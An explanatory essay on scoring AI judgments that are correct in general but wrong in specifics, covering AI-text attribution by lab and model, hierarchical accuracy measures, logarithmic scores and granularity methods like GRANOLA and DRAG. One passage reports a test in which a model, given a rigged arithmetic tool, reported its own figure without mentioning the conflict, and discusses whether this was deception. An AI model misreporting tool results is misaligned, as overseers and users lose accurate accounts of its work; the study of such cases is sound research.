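# Scoring and using AI judgments that are right in general and wrong in the specifics

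## What it means to be right at one level and wrong at another

Many questions that people ask AI systems can be answered at several levels of detail. If someone asks where a text came from, a system could answer that a machine wrote it, name the company that made the machine, or name the exact model and version. Current systems often get the broad answer right and the narrow one wrong.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested whether five language models could name the lab, model family and specific version behind a text. The test used 2,542 stories, news articles and op-eds by 34 language models from 11 labs, and the detectors had no web access and no list of candidates. The strongest detector, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the right lab for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but it identified the exact model for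 only one of the 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. The usual mistake was to name an older model from the same lab.

The lab-level figure covers only texts that came from those three labs, and a reader with a disputed text does not know whether it is one of them. Fable 5.2 also attributed many texts from smaller labs to Anthropic, so its answer "Anthropic" was right only 51% of the time on this collection.

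The *verdict* is the broad judgment at the top of an answer, such as "AI-written" or "the fault is in the payment service". An *attribution* is a narrower claim, made alongside the verdict, about which source, place, cause or piece of evidence is involved. A *level* is a degree of specificity in a set of possible answers ordered from coarse to fine. Desai and colleagues used three levels below "AI-written": lab (Anthropic), family (Claude Opus) and exact model (Claude Opus 5.5). *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) used continent, country, region and city for places.

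Levels are *nested* when every finer answer entails the coarser one. If Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a text, then an Anthropic model wrote it, and therefore an AI wrote it. Official statistics also depend on nested levels. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of class 1.3.2, which is inside class 1.3, which is inside class 1, and cites the International Labour Organization's occupation codes as a real case.

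When categories are nested, a question has more than one correct answer. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, note that a photograph of a Labrador is also a photograph of a dog, a mammal and an animal. Under *hierarchical correctness*, an answer is correct if it is the most specific true answer or any broader category that contains it. Goren and colleagues call this definition incomplete by itself, because a classifier could score 100% by labelling every picture with the broadest category in the tree. It has to be paired with a measure of specificity, meaning how many possibilities an answer rules out.

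The definition also counts "golden retriever" as incorrect for a Labrador, even though it entails the true answer "dog". To record that the classifier correctly identified a dog, someone has to mark the same answer again at that more general level. Desai and colleagues did this by marking each answer separately for lab, family and model.

### Four kinds of finer claim

Attributions differ in how they relate to the verdict above them, and this affects what follows when one turns out to be false.

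The simplest kind of specific claim names a narrower class, such as the exact model rather than the lab, or a breed rather than "dog". The narrower claim usually implies the broader one, though sometimes only loosely. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to translate activations, the lists of numbers inside a language model as it processes text, into English descriptions. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description had the theme right but included a false claim that the passage referred to a specific source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. "Mentions this source" is narrower than "concerns Korean historical records" in an everyday sense, but it doesn't strictly imply the broader claim, because a text on another subject could mention the source in passing.

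Locations in space or time also nest. In August 2025, social media users asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, about a photograph of a severely underweight girl. Grok answered that it showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, in October 2018. It actually showed nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in Gaza City on August 2, 2025 (Al-Monitor, 2025). Grok was wrong about the child, the country and the year, but its answer entailed that the photograph was real, which was true.

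This did little to help Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker who faced accusations of spreading disinformation after posting the picture. The dispute was about whether the picture came from the war in Gaza, so the place and date were the verdict. Which claim counts as the verdict depends on what the person asking needs to know.

The possible causes of a behavior are often separate explanations, not general and specific versions of the same one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. A judge can safely say that it misreported the tool's result, but why it did so is a separate claim. It may have planned to deceive the user, or it may have worked out 491 before calling the tool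 and relied on its own figure. The English descriptions of its activations referred to deception only when it gave the misreported answer, not in the run-up to it. The researchers therefore took these descriptions as a sign that the model registered the discrepancy. A second method, which traces the internal features that lead to an output, supported the explanation that the model had relied on a precomputed answer.

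Neither cause entails the verdict. A model can compute an answer in advance and still report what the tool returned. It is true that the full sentence "it misreported the result because it meant to deceive" entails "it misreported the result", but only because the sentence repeats the verdict inside itself. The new information is the intention, and that can be false while the misreport is real. (Some causes do nest. If a bad configuration file in the payment service caused an outage, then the fault was in the payment service.)

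The fourth kind of finer claim is the evidence a system offers for its verdict. Either the verdict or the evidence can be right when the other is wrong.

A correct verdict can rest on false or missing evidence. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks each step of a model's reasoning against a source text, found that 49.5% of the reasoning traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. In some, the model had relied on memorized knowledge that happened to match. In others, a later step corrected the error. *EviDial* (2026) tested predictions of depression. Three models each got 52 of 87 predictions right, and all three were right on the same 42. Only 8 of those 42 had sufficient evidence for the label, while 28 had partial evidence or none, and 6 had sufficient evidence for the opposite label. In this small sample, agreement among the three models did not mean that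 the evidence supported their answer.

A detector can also cite true evidence for a false verdict. Claude Opus 5.5, another of the detectors that Desai and colleagues tested, sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date before 2022, when chatbots were not yet widely used. The date may well be there, but a person can write an essay in 2019 and have a model rewrite it in 2026 with the old date intact. On texts with human ideas and AI prose, the detector's accuracy about the prose was 35.4% when it made this argument, down from 80.3%.

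Disagreement about evidence is a weaker warning sign than it seems, because a text can contain several adequate clues. Desai and colleagues compared explanations from Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 2,854 documents. The two models agreed on who wrote the prose 97% of the time, but their overlap on which evidence decided the matter was only 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both may still have had good reasons. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study of scientific fact-checking, assesses the verdict and the reasoning separately, and it accepts reasoning that differs from the human experts' as long as it is grounded and sufficient.

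### Why the finer claim is never the more probable one

Take a coarse claim C, "lab A's model wrote this", and a finer claim F that entails it, "model A1 wrote this". C can be true in two ways that exclude each other: either F is true, or C is true without F because some other model from lab A wrote the text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Probability* gives the law for such cases, which is that the probabilities of mutually inconsistent claims add:

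P(C) = P(F) + P(C and not F)

The last term cannot be negative, so P(F) can at most equal P(C). They are equal only if the last term is zero, for instance if lab A has only ever made one model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* gives axioms under which a claim supports, to degree 1, whatever it entails, so anyone who is sure of the model can also be sure of the lab. Being sure of the lab is not generally enough to be sure of the model.

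New evidence does not change this. A watermark that pointed to A1 would make A1 more probable, perhaps much more, but "lab A" would still be at least as probable.

Measured accuracy also falls from lab to family to exact model. Across all 11 labs, Fable 5.2 identified the correct lab for 59.9% of texts, the correct family for 41.0% and the exact model for 10.7%. If a detector scored higher on models than on labs, the likely cause would be a marking error.

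The rule applies to causes and evidence only when we judge the answer as a whole. "AI-written, as the mixed curly and straight apostrophes show" is true only if both parts are true, so it cannot be more probable than "AI-written". But the claim that the page mixes the two kinds of apostrophe can easily, by itself, be more probable than the verdict, since anyone can check the page.

The statement "GPT-5.4 wrote this" expresses equal confidence about the model, the lab and the use of AI, although the three may deserve very different degrees of belief. People also tend to find detailed claims more believable. Ellinger and Groh use Einstein's date of birth to illustrate how an answer can obscure these differences in confidence. A model's repeated answers may disagree about the day and month but all agree on 1879. If the model then answers "probably March 10, 1879", the "probably" doesn't show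 whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year.

AI models often give wrong answers without hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (ones that anyone can download), asking each question once in full and once without the person or thing it was about. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge. Hardly any of these were emphatic. Most were plain statements or had a mild qualifier like "likely", which the raters did not count as a hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so hedges were somewhat informative, but the lack of one did not make an answer reliable. The models ran with their reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the figures may not apply to the strongest systems.

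Readers can misread a confidence figure in the same way. Fable 5.2 attributed one short story to Google's Gemini 3 Flash with 40% confidence. The 40% applies to the model's full name, and Desai and colleagues warn against reading such a figure as the probability that the lab is right. The accompanying explanation did make clear that the doubt was about the version: "The specific version remains a best guess."

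### A running example

Suppose people disagree about who wrote a text, and the five possible sources are a human, models A1 and A2 from lab A, and models B1 and B2 from lab B. On the available evidence, their probabilities are as follows.

| Source | Lab | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human | none | 0.04 |
| A1 | A | 0.34 |
| A2 | A | 0.28 |
| B1 | B | 0.20 |
| B2 | B | 0.14 |

Only one source can be correct, so the probability of a broader answer is the sum of the probabilities of the sources it includes. "AI-written" has a probability of 0.34 + 0.28 + 0.20 + 0.14 = 0.96, and "Lab A" has 0.34 + 0.28 = 0.62. The most likely single model, A1, has 0.34. Someone can therefore be nearly sure that an AI wrote the text and still expect to be wrong about any model they name.

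Goren and colleagues give a medical parallel in which a classifier assigns a probability of 0.33 to each of three subtypes of malignant brain tumour. If it may only name a subtype, and only when its confidence is high, it can't give an answer. Yet the three subtypes add up to a 0.99 probability that the tumour is malignant, which is what the doctor most urgently needs to know.

The example makes two assumptions that often fail in real cases. The first is that the list of sources is complete. In tests by Desai and colleagues, the three strongest detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude, so the true source was barely a candidate for those texts. The second is that the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that A1 wrote about 34 of every 100 texts given these same probabilities.

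If we accept both, suppose the answer for 100 such texts is "AI-written, by A1". It would be completely right for 34. For 28 it would have the right lab but the wrong model, and for another 34 it would be right only that an AI was the author. The remaining 4 would be human-written. The most likely result, in 62 of the 100 cases, is therefore that the answer correctly identifies the text as AI-written but names the wrong model.

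The entailment rule is also limited to comparing claims along one branch. "Lab B" is a broader answer than "A1", but both have a probability of 0.34 (0.20 + 0.14 for "Lab B").

Anyone using such an answer faces three questions. The first is how to score it. If A2 turns out to be the author, "A1" is false, but it seems odd to mark it down as heavily as "human". The second is how specific the answer should have been. "AI-written" is the safest choice and may be enough for a magazine editor with a rule against AI text, but it is of little use to someone who wants to complain to the lab responsible, who might reasonably prefer "lab A" at 0.62. The third is what a wrong detail implies for the verdict. If it emerges that A1 did not yet exist when the text appeared, the reader has to decide whether to drop only the name or doubt the whole answer. That depends on whether the detector's reasons for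 "A1" were also its reasons for "AI-written".

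## Setting the levels and scoring answers against them

The levels a scorer recognises determine whether "A1" deserves any credit when A2 wrote the text. Someone has to set those levels before seeing the answers. Otherwise a scorer can always count a wrong answer as right by describing it broadly enough.

### Drawing up the levels

A level is worth having if someone would act differently on an answer at that level. The magazine editor can act on "AI-written" and the complainant on "lab A", while lab A's engineers would learn from "A1" which model to examine. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (Plaud, Perez-Lebel et al., 2025) makes the same point about cancer, where the broad diagnosis is useful if one treatment works on several types. A level that nobody would act on should be removed, because an extra level can raise a score without any change in the answers, as the formulas below show.

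The next step is to check that the levels nest, meaning that no finer answer can be true while the broader one is false. Suppose lab B takes an open model from lab A, trains it further and releases it as B3. If the scorer accepts both labs as correct for a text by B3, then B3 has two parents and the levels no longer form a tree. *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification* (Kosmopoulos, Partalas and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which adding a second parent to the predicted class lowers one common score from 0.66 to 0.57, although the mistake is the same. The simplest remedy is a written rule, for instance that "lab" means the company that released the final version.

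Answers at the same level should also be mutually exclusive, which they aren't if A1 drafted a text and B1 edited it. The scorer can add a "mixed" category or ask about the drafting and the editing separately. The list also needs a place for sources nobody thought of. Plaud and colleagues point out that any category can have an extra child for cases that belong to the category but to none of its listed members, such as "lab A, some other model". This gives the scorer a correct answer to compare with, though it doesn't make a detector any better at recognising an unfamiliar model.

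Some honest answers don't match any single category in the tree. An investigator torn between A1 and B1 could say "A1 or B1", which has a probability of 0.54 in the running example. If only the tree's categories are allowed, the investigator has to answer "AI-written" instead. *Set-valued prediction in hierarchical classification with constrained representation complexity* (Mortier, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) calls this limit "a very strong restriction" and proposes relaxing it. A scorer who wants to accept such answers should decide beforehand how much credit they earn.

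### Writing the reference answers

Each level needs a list of every wording that counts as correct. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) uses a list of sets, ordered from most to least specific. For the headquarters of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, the first set contains "Barbican Centre" and "The Barbican", which are equally good answers. "London" can go in the second set and "UK" in the third. For AI models, the accepted wordings would include marketing names, version numbers and the names programmers use.

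Several different answers may also be right at the same level. *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) separates questions like "What awards did Barack Obama receive?" from questions like "Where was Barack Obama born?" None of the awards is a vaguer version of another. The birthplace is one place that can be described as a hospital, as Honolulu or as the United States. If two faults jointly caused an outage, the reference should list both as acceptable causes.

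Scorers who skip this step end up with questions that have no single best answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) repeatedly found such questions in the test sets it examined, including some with duplicate options and some whose answers depend on a convention. It argues that they may be harmless in training data, where the noise averages out, but are poorly suited to ranking models.

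Sometimes the correct answer is known only at a general level. Suppose records establish that a text came from lab A but not which model wrote it, and a detector answers "A1", one of lab A's models. Researchers disagree on how to score this. Ellinger and Groh mark an answer that is more specific than the reference as incorrect, because they cannot verify the extra detail. Valmadre (2022), in *Hierarchical classification at multiple operating points*, cuts the answer back to the reference's level, here "lab A", and counts it as correct.

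It is better to score the two levels of "A1" separately, marking the lab right and the model *unverifiable*. Marking the whole answer wrong would penalize a detector that may be right, while cutting it back to "lab A" would let a detector invent model names without penalty. The scorer should leave unverifiable answers out of the accuracy figure for models but report how many there were. Without that count, a detector could look good by naming models mainly where nobody can check.

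### The ceiling that wrong labels impose

Reference labels contain mistakes too. If 80% of the fine labels are right, a judge that always gives the true answer will match the reference about 80% of the time and be marked wrong the rest of the time.

Coarse labels usually have a higher accuracy ceiling. If the reference says A1 and the author was really A2, the label names the wrong model but still the right lab. Some of the drop in accuracy from lab to model may therefore come from errors in the labels rather than from the judge, so it makes sense to estimate the ceiling separately for each level.

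*TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, shows how to do this cheaply. The dataset records two "witnesses" for each label, and a listener checked a sample of 197 clips. Where the witnesses agreed, 99.3% of the labels were right. Where they disagreed, 93.5% were. Agreed labels made up 62.3% of the test set and disputed ones 37.7%, so the overall estimate is

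0.623 × 99.3% + 0.377 × 93.5% = 97.1%

The best model scored 86.13%, which left about 11 points for real improvement. A score well above 97.1% would have meant the model was reproducing the labeller's errors. The 97.1% estimate is rough because it rests on one listener, who got three of 197 judgments wrong.

When a language model writes the labels, agreement with them is even harder to interpret. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), the same model wrote and then screened the labels. At least 3.5% of the test labels remained contestable, so a score within 3.5 points of the maximum could not be distinguished from a perfect one. The study rightly describes its accuracy figures as agreement with that labeller.

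The ceiling is the highest score a judge could get without copying mistakes, so it doesn't measure how good a particular judge is. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025), on medical diagnosis, calculates a best and a worst case by assuming that a model and its labeller agree as much, or as little, as their error rates allow. We can use similar reasoning in reverse. Suppose 80% of the labels are right and a judge agrees with 80% of them. The judge could be perfect and disagree only with the wrong labels, or it could share all the labeller's errors and make as many again of its own, which would make its true accuracy 60%. The second possibility is serious if the judge and the labeller are related models.

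Some of the remaining errors may be the judge's own rather than mistakes in the labels. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that label noise explained more than half of the models' failures on most of the benchmarks it studied, but real failures remained after the benchmarks were cleaned up. The only way to tell the two apart is to recheck the cases where the judge and the reference disagree, plus a sample of those where they agree.

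### What each measure counts

We can draw the running example as a tree. The *root*, at the top, is the empty answer "someone or something wrote this". It branches into "human" and "AI-written", "AI-written" branches into labs A and B, and each lab branches into two models. The *leaves*, which have nothing below them, are the five possible sources. Suppose A1 wrote the text.

*Exact accuracy* gives 1 for the true leaf and 0 for anything else. It treats "A2", "lab A" and "human" as equally bad.

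*Hierarchical accuracy* gives 1 for any hierarchically correct answer, so always answering with the root scores 100%. Less extreme vagueness also inflates accuracy in practice. When Ellinger and Groh reduced a small model's answers about dates of birth and death to the century, its accuracy rose from 13.84% to 87.11%. On their scale of usefulness, where 100 means giving the exact day every time, the century answers scored 3.40.

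*Hierarchical precision* and *hierarchical recall* give partial credit. The scorer expands the answer into a set that includes every category above it, does the same for the truth, and counts the overlap:

precision = categories in both sets / categories in the answer's set

recall = categories in both sets / categories in the truth's set

If we leave out the root, the answer "A2" becomes {AI-written, lab A, A2} and the correct answer, "A1", becomes {AI-written, lab A, A1}. The sets share two of their three categories, so precision and recall are both 0.67. Precision and recall are usually combined as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

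These scores depend on how many levels the scorer happened to include. Adding a redundant level, "written by a language model", between "AI-written" and the two labs raises the F1 of "B1" from 0.33 to 0.50. Kosmopoulos and colleagues criticise the measure for this. They also show that F1 can't distinguish an answer that is too specific from one that is too vague. F1 is 0.80 whether the truth is "lab A" and the answer is "A1" or the truth is "A1" and the answer is "lab A", although only the first answer claims more than is true.

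*Tree distance* is the number of steps along the branches from the answer to the truth, so lower is better. A2 is two steps from A1, up to lab A and down again. Its weakness is that "B1" and "human" are both four steps from A1, although only "B1" gets the verdict right. Some versions give more weight to steps near the top of the tree, which would separate these two answers, but someone has to choose the weights.

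The *information-weighted score* starts from how many possibilities an answer leaves open. Goren and colleagues use this formula for the information in a category, or node, of the tree:

information = 1 − log(leaves under the node) / log(all leaves)

The root gets 0 and every leaf gets 1. "Lab A" gets 1 − log 2 / log 5 = 0.57, and "AI-written" gets 1 − log 4 / log 5 = 0.14. A true answer scores its information value, and a false answer scores 0. The weakness is that "A2" and "human" get the same score when both are false.

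The table gives the scores when A1 is the author, with "human" added for comparison.

| Answer | Exact accuracy | Hierarchical accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tree distance (lower is better) | Information-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Lab A | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.57 |
| A2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | 0 |
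| AI-written | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.14 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 4 | 0 |
| Human | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A1 comes first or joint first on every measure. The order of "A2" and "AI-written" depends on the measure. "A2" scores higher on F1, at 0.67 to 0.50, while "AI-written" scores higher on hierarchical accuracy and the information-weighted score. The two tie on tree distance and exact accuracy.

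Plaud and colleagues propose two conditions for a sensible measure, which help explain the disagreement. If the truth lies outside a category, naming that category should score worse than naming its parent. If the truth lies inside it, naming it should score better. So "lab A" should score better than "A2", which is false, and better than "AI-written", which is vaguer. Exact accuracy and hierarchical accuracy fail this test because each gives "lab A" and "AI-written" the same mark. But the conditions only compare an answer with its parent. They don't settle whether a specific answer with a wrong detail is better than a vague one that is entirely true, and I don't think any formula could settle that unless we know what the answer is for.

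The choice of measure affects how systems rank, as Kosmopoulos and colleagues found when they applied several measures to real entries in two large text-classification contests. The older measures are still in use. *Hierarchical Prompt Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, reports tree distance along with hierarchical precision and recall. Reporting several measures is a reasonable precaution if the researchers chose them before seeing the results. The measure also determines which answer a system should give when it is unsure, so a system tuned for one measure may score poorly on another.

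### Information is not usefulness

"AI-written" scores only 0.14 for information, though it may be the one thing the editor needs to know. The score is low because it is calculated by counting leaves, and four of the five possible sources are AI models, so the answer rules out only the human.

So the score depends on facts that have nothing to do with the case. If lab B released ten more models, there would be 15 leaves, and the information in "AI-written" would fall from 0.14 to 0.03, even though the editor's decision would be the same. Counting levels instead of leaves doesn't help, because "Human" is one step below the root and A1 is three steps below, yet both are as specific as the tree allows. Amigó and Delgado (2022) point out more generally, in *Evaluating Extreme Hierarchical Multi-label Classification*, that a category near the top can be rare and one at the bottom can be common.

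They measure the information in a category as −log₂ of its frequency, so rarer categories carry more information. Suppose 5% of a magazine's submissions are AI-written, and the four models produce equal shares of them. "AI-written" then carries 4.3 bits and "A1" carries 6.3, so the broad answer has about two thirds of the information in the exact one. This figure is more sensible for the magazine than 0.14, but it still measures how surprising an answer is, not how valuable it is.

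To measure value, the scorer has to consider what people would do with each answer. For the editor, every answer except "human" leads to the correct decision. For the person complaining to the lab, "A2" is as good as "A1", because the complaint goes to the same lab. "AI-written" doesn't help this person, and "B1" does harm, since it sends the complaint to a company that had nothing to do with the text. If someone can put even rough numbers on these outcomes, their average is more informative than anything in the table. Otherwise, it is safest to report accuracy at each level and let readers use the level they need.

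### Scoring probabilities with the logarithmic score

When a system gives a probability for every possible source, the scorer can use the *logarithmic score*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the system gave the true source. Lower scores are better, and a probability of 1 scores 0.

The logarithmic score is a *proper* scoring rule. *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks* (2024) explains that the expected score under such a rule is best when the stated probabilities are the true ones. A system therefore can't expect to gain by exaggerating or understating its confidence.

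It also splits neatly into a part for the verdict and a part for the detail. The probability of A1 is the probability that the text is AI-written, times the probability of A1 given that it is AI-written. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

−log P(A1) = −log P(AI-written) − log P(A1 given AI-written)

With natural logarithms and the probabilities from the running example, this is

1.08 = 0.04 + 1.04

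Nearly all of the penalty is for uncertainty about the detail. This part can be split again into 0.44 for the lab given AI authorship and 0.60 for the model given the lab. Valmadre gives the general version, in which the total penalty adds one term for each step down the tree.

Two detectors can have the same total but differ in the verdict and detail parts. A second detector might also give A1 a probability of 0.34, but give "human" 0.40 instead of 0.04. Its total would also be 1.08, but its verdict part would be 0.51, more than ten times the first detector's, and its detail part would be only 0.57. An editor should prefer the first detector, while someone who already knows that a machine wrote the text and only wants to know which one should prefer the second.

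A scorer who cares more about the verdict can give its term more weight. Valmadre describes an existing method whose weights shrink at each step down the tree. Positive weights fixed in advance preserve the incentive to be honest, because each conditional probability has its own term, and reporting the true probability still gives the best expected score on that term.

The method has two practical drawbacks. First, a system that gives the true source a probability of 0 gets an infinite penalty, which is another reason to include "some other model" in the list. Second, many systems report a confidence only for the answer they give. If a detector outputs "Gemini 3 Flash, 40%", we can't calculate the verdict part, because we don't know how it would divide the other 60% between other Google models, other labs and human authors.

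### Accuracy on the detail when the verdict is right

For systems that give only an answer, there is a simpler way to separate the two parts. *Conditional fine accuracy* is the share of fine attributions that are right among the cases where the verdict is right:

conditional fine accuracy = cases with verdict and detail both right / cases with the verdict right

In the running example, a detector that always answers "AI-written, by A1" has a conditional fine accuracy of 34/96 (35%) for the model and 62/96 (65%) for the lab.

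The same calculation shows where a real detector, Fable 5.2, loses accuracy. We divide its accuracy at each level by its accuracy at the level above. When it named the right lab, it also named the right family 68% of the time (41.0/59.9). When it named the right family, it also named the exact model only 26% of the time (10.7/41.0). Most of its difficulty was therefore in telling apart models from the same family.

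The denominator for naming the model should include only AI-written texts whose true model can be verified. Human-written texts have no model to name, so counting a correct "human" verdict as a success would make the detector look better at naming models than it is.

Conditional fine accuracy can also overrate a detector that rarely labels a text as AI-written. Suppose that, out of 900 AI-written texts, one detector recognises only the ten most obvious and names the right model for nine, which gives 90%. Another recognises 860 and names the right model for 430, which gives only 50% despite far more correct attributions. The conditional figure means little unless the number of correct verdicts is reported with it.

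### Guessing and chance

An accuracy of 60% means different things at different levels, because broad answers are easier to get right by luck. The test by Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 labs, so someone who knew the list and guessed at random would get the lab right 9% of the time and the model right 3% of the time.

Random guessing is often too weak a baseline, since a constant answer can do much better. Suppose a test contains 100 human-written texts and 225 by each of the models A1, A2, B1 and B2. A program that ignores the text and always answers "AI-written, by A1" gets the verdict right for 90% of all texts. Among the AI-written ones, it is right about the lab for 50% and about the model for 25%. The program has no skill, yet its results look like those of a system that is right in general and wrong in the specifics. Each level therefore needs its own baseline, and the best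 constant answer is a good one to start with.

A guesser may also pick up clues from the question. Yona and colleagues note that someone could guess from a Russian-sounding name that a person was born in Russia, but would find the city much harder to guess. Ellinger and Groh tested a similar baseline by comparing models' answers with generic ones, such as "an author", that anybody could give after reading the question. They ranked a correct answer above no answer, no answer above a wrong one, and the more specific answer higher if both were correct. The generic answers won more often than they lost against every model, including those the researchers had trained to choose a suitable level of detail. This is partly because the ranking penalizes errors so heavily, but it also shows that a vague answer can be correct without any knowledge of the subject.

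At the most specific level, the usual scoring encourages guesses. If only the exact model earns a point and a wrong answer loses none, then answering "A1" earns an average of 0.34 points in the running example, while "Lab A" and "I don't know" earn 0. To get the best score, a system must always name a model, even if that answer has a two-in-three chance of being wrong. Ellinger and Groh cite 2025 work by Kalai and colleagues, who attribute some of language models' false statements to this kind of scoring in both training and testing.

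A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer loses one point, answering "A1" scores 0.34 − 0.66 = −0.32 on average, so it is better to say nothing. In general, if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, naming the model scores better on average than saying nothing only if the probability of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% when c is 1.

Ellinger and Groh use a penalty of this size. A correct answer earns between 0 and 1 depending on how specific it is, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1 because it can mislead someone, while silence can't. But the penalty is the same however small the mistake, so a birth date with the right year and the wrong day scores −1, as does one in the wrong century. To tell these apart, we still need to measure accuracy at each level.

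### GRANOLA and its successors

Yona and colleagues began multi-level answer scoring for language models. They suspected that models often know a fact, such as Einstein's date of birth, roughly but state it too precisely, so ordinary scoring marks the whole answer wrong.

Their method, GRANOLA (from "granularity of labels"), adds coarser correct answers to an existing set of questions. They took questions about people, places and works, looked up short descriptions of these in the Wikidata database, and had a language model write a list of answers from fine to coarse. This produced 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 acceptable answers each. When the researchers checked 124 questions by hand, all the answers were factually correct, but 6% of the questions had a trivially vague answer (such as "a music label") and 9% had a problem with the order of the levels.

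An answer counts as accurate if it matches any entry on the list. A separate informativeness score is 1 for a match with the finest entry and lower for each coarser one. The formula is exp(−λ(i − 1)), where i is the matched entry's position on the list and λ sets how quickly the score falls.

They also introduced DRAG (Decoding with Response Aggregation), a method for producing answers at a suitable level. The model first answers the same question several times, with some randomness. A language model then returns the most specific statement consistent with all the answers, or "I don't know" if they have nothing useful in common. For example, three dates in 1958 become "1958", and Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin become "Germany".

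The researchers tested two of Google's PaLM 2 models. With ordinary decoding, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by only about 5 points, because the models seldom gave any. With DRAG, accepting them raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. That gain is the difference between two ways of marking the same DRAG answers, not between DRAG and ordinary decoding.

The comparison between methods also favours DRAG, though. With ordinary decoding, the medium-sized PaLM 2 model answered 50% of the questions wrongly. Several alternatives cut this to between 35% and 37%, but some did so by producing "I don't know" for as many as 20% of the questions. DRAG had a similar error rate and produced "I don't know" for only 7%. About 20% of its answers were correct at a coarser level, compared with 5% for ordinary decoding.

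Measuring how similar an answer is in meaning to the most specific acceptable answer would be easier than listing every acceptable answer, but it failed when Yona and colleagues tried it with an automatic similarity score. Exact answers scored 0.83 on average, correct but coarse answers 0.28, and wrong answers 0.26. The score therefore barely separates a correct but coarse answer, such as "London" for a question about the Barbican Centre, from a wrong one.

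Ellinger and Groh later replaced the arbitrary value of λ with measured uncertainty where they could. For dates, they start from an interval of 1,000 years and measure, on a logarithmic scale, how far the answer narrows it. By my calculation from their formula, a correct century scores 0.18, a correct year 0.54 and a correct day 1. For places, they count how many cities in their data are still possible given the answer. They also added the penalty for errors, because GRANOLA's informativeness score gave 0 both to a wrong answer and to "I don't know".

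Their results for DRAG on four newer models were mixed. DRAG improved the usefulness score in six of eight comparisons. Accuracy on dates rose from 61% to 71% for Qwen3.5-9B but fell from 38% to 23% for the smaller Ministral 3 3B. The smallest model sometimes repeated parts of the instructions instead of combining the answers. DRAG seems to need a model that can do the second step reliably.

Another change is to drop the list of levels. *Granuscore* (2026) estimates how fine-grained any text is without a reference answer, and it reproduces the order of the levels in the GRANOLA questions well. It did less well on free-form answers. Ellinger and Groh compared it with human judgments of which of two answers was more specific, and agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counting words reached 0.38, and combining the two reached 0.48. People find this hard too, since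 two annotators agreed on only 68% of 200 pairs before discussing them. I would use such a measure to track whether a system is becoming vaguer over time, but writing down the levels in advance is still more dependable when it is possible.

### What to report

No single number can do all of this, but a short list covers most of it:

- For each level, the number of answers that were right, wrong and unverifiable, and the number that stopped at a broader level or gave no answer. A drop in errors may only mean that the system has become vaguer, and these counts make that visible.
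- Next to each accuracy figure, the score of the best constant answer and the estimated ceiling from wrong labels. If the fine labels are 80% right and a constant answer scores 25%, a result of 70% is much better than it looks.
- Conditional fine accuracy, with the number of correct verdicts it is based on.
- The logarithmic score, split into verdict and detail, if the system gives a full set of probabilities.

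If the report has room for one combined score, that score should penalize errors, and the report should state the penalty and the credit for each level so that readers with different needs can recalculate it. *Revisiting Hierarchical Text Classification* (2024) adds that a system with an adjustable confidence threshold should be tested at several settings. A single setting may favor one system over another.

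## Choosing how specific an answer should be

A detector with the probabilities in the running example could answer "AI-written", "lab A" or "A1", and each answer would suit some users. Choosing among them requires a trustworthy probability for each level and some idea of what right and wrong answers are worth.

### Confidence at each level

The sums in the running example are only as accurate as the leaf probabilities. Classifiers are often overconfident, so Goren and colleagues first correct these probabilities by *temperature scaling*, which divides the classifier's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. The number is fitted on cases with known answers, and a number above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme.

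The correction has to come first because small errors add up. If the probability for each of the four AI models is 0.03 too high, no single error looks serious, but the total for "AI-written" should be 0.84 instead of 0.96. The chance of a human author is then 0.16, four times the stated 0.04.

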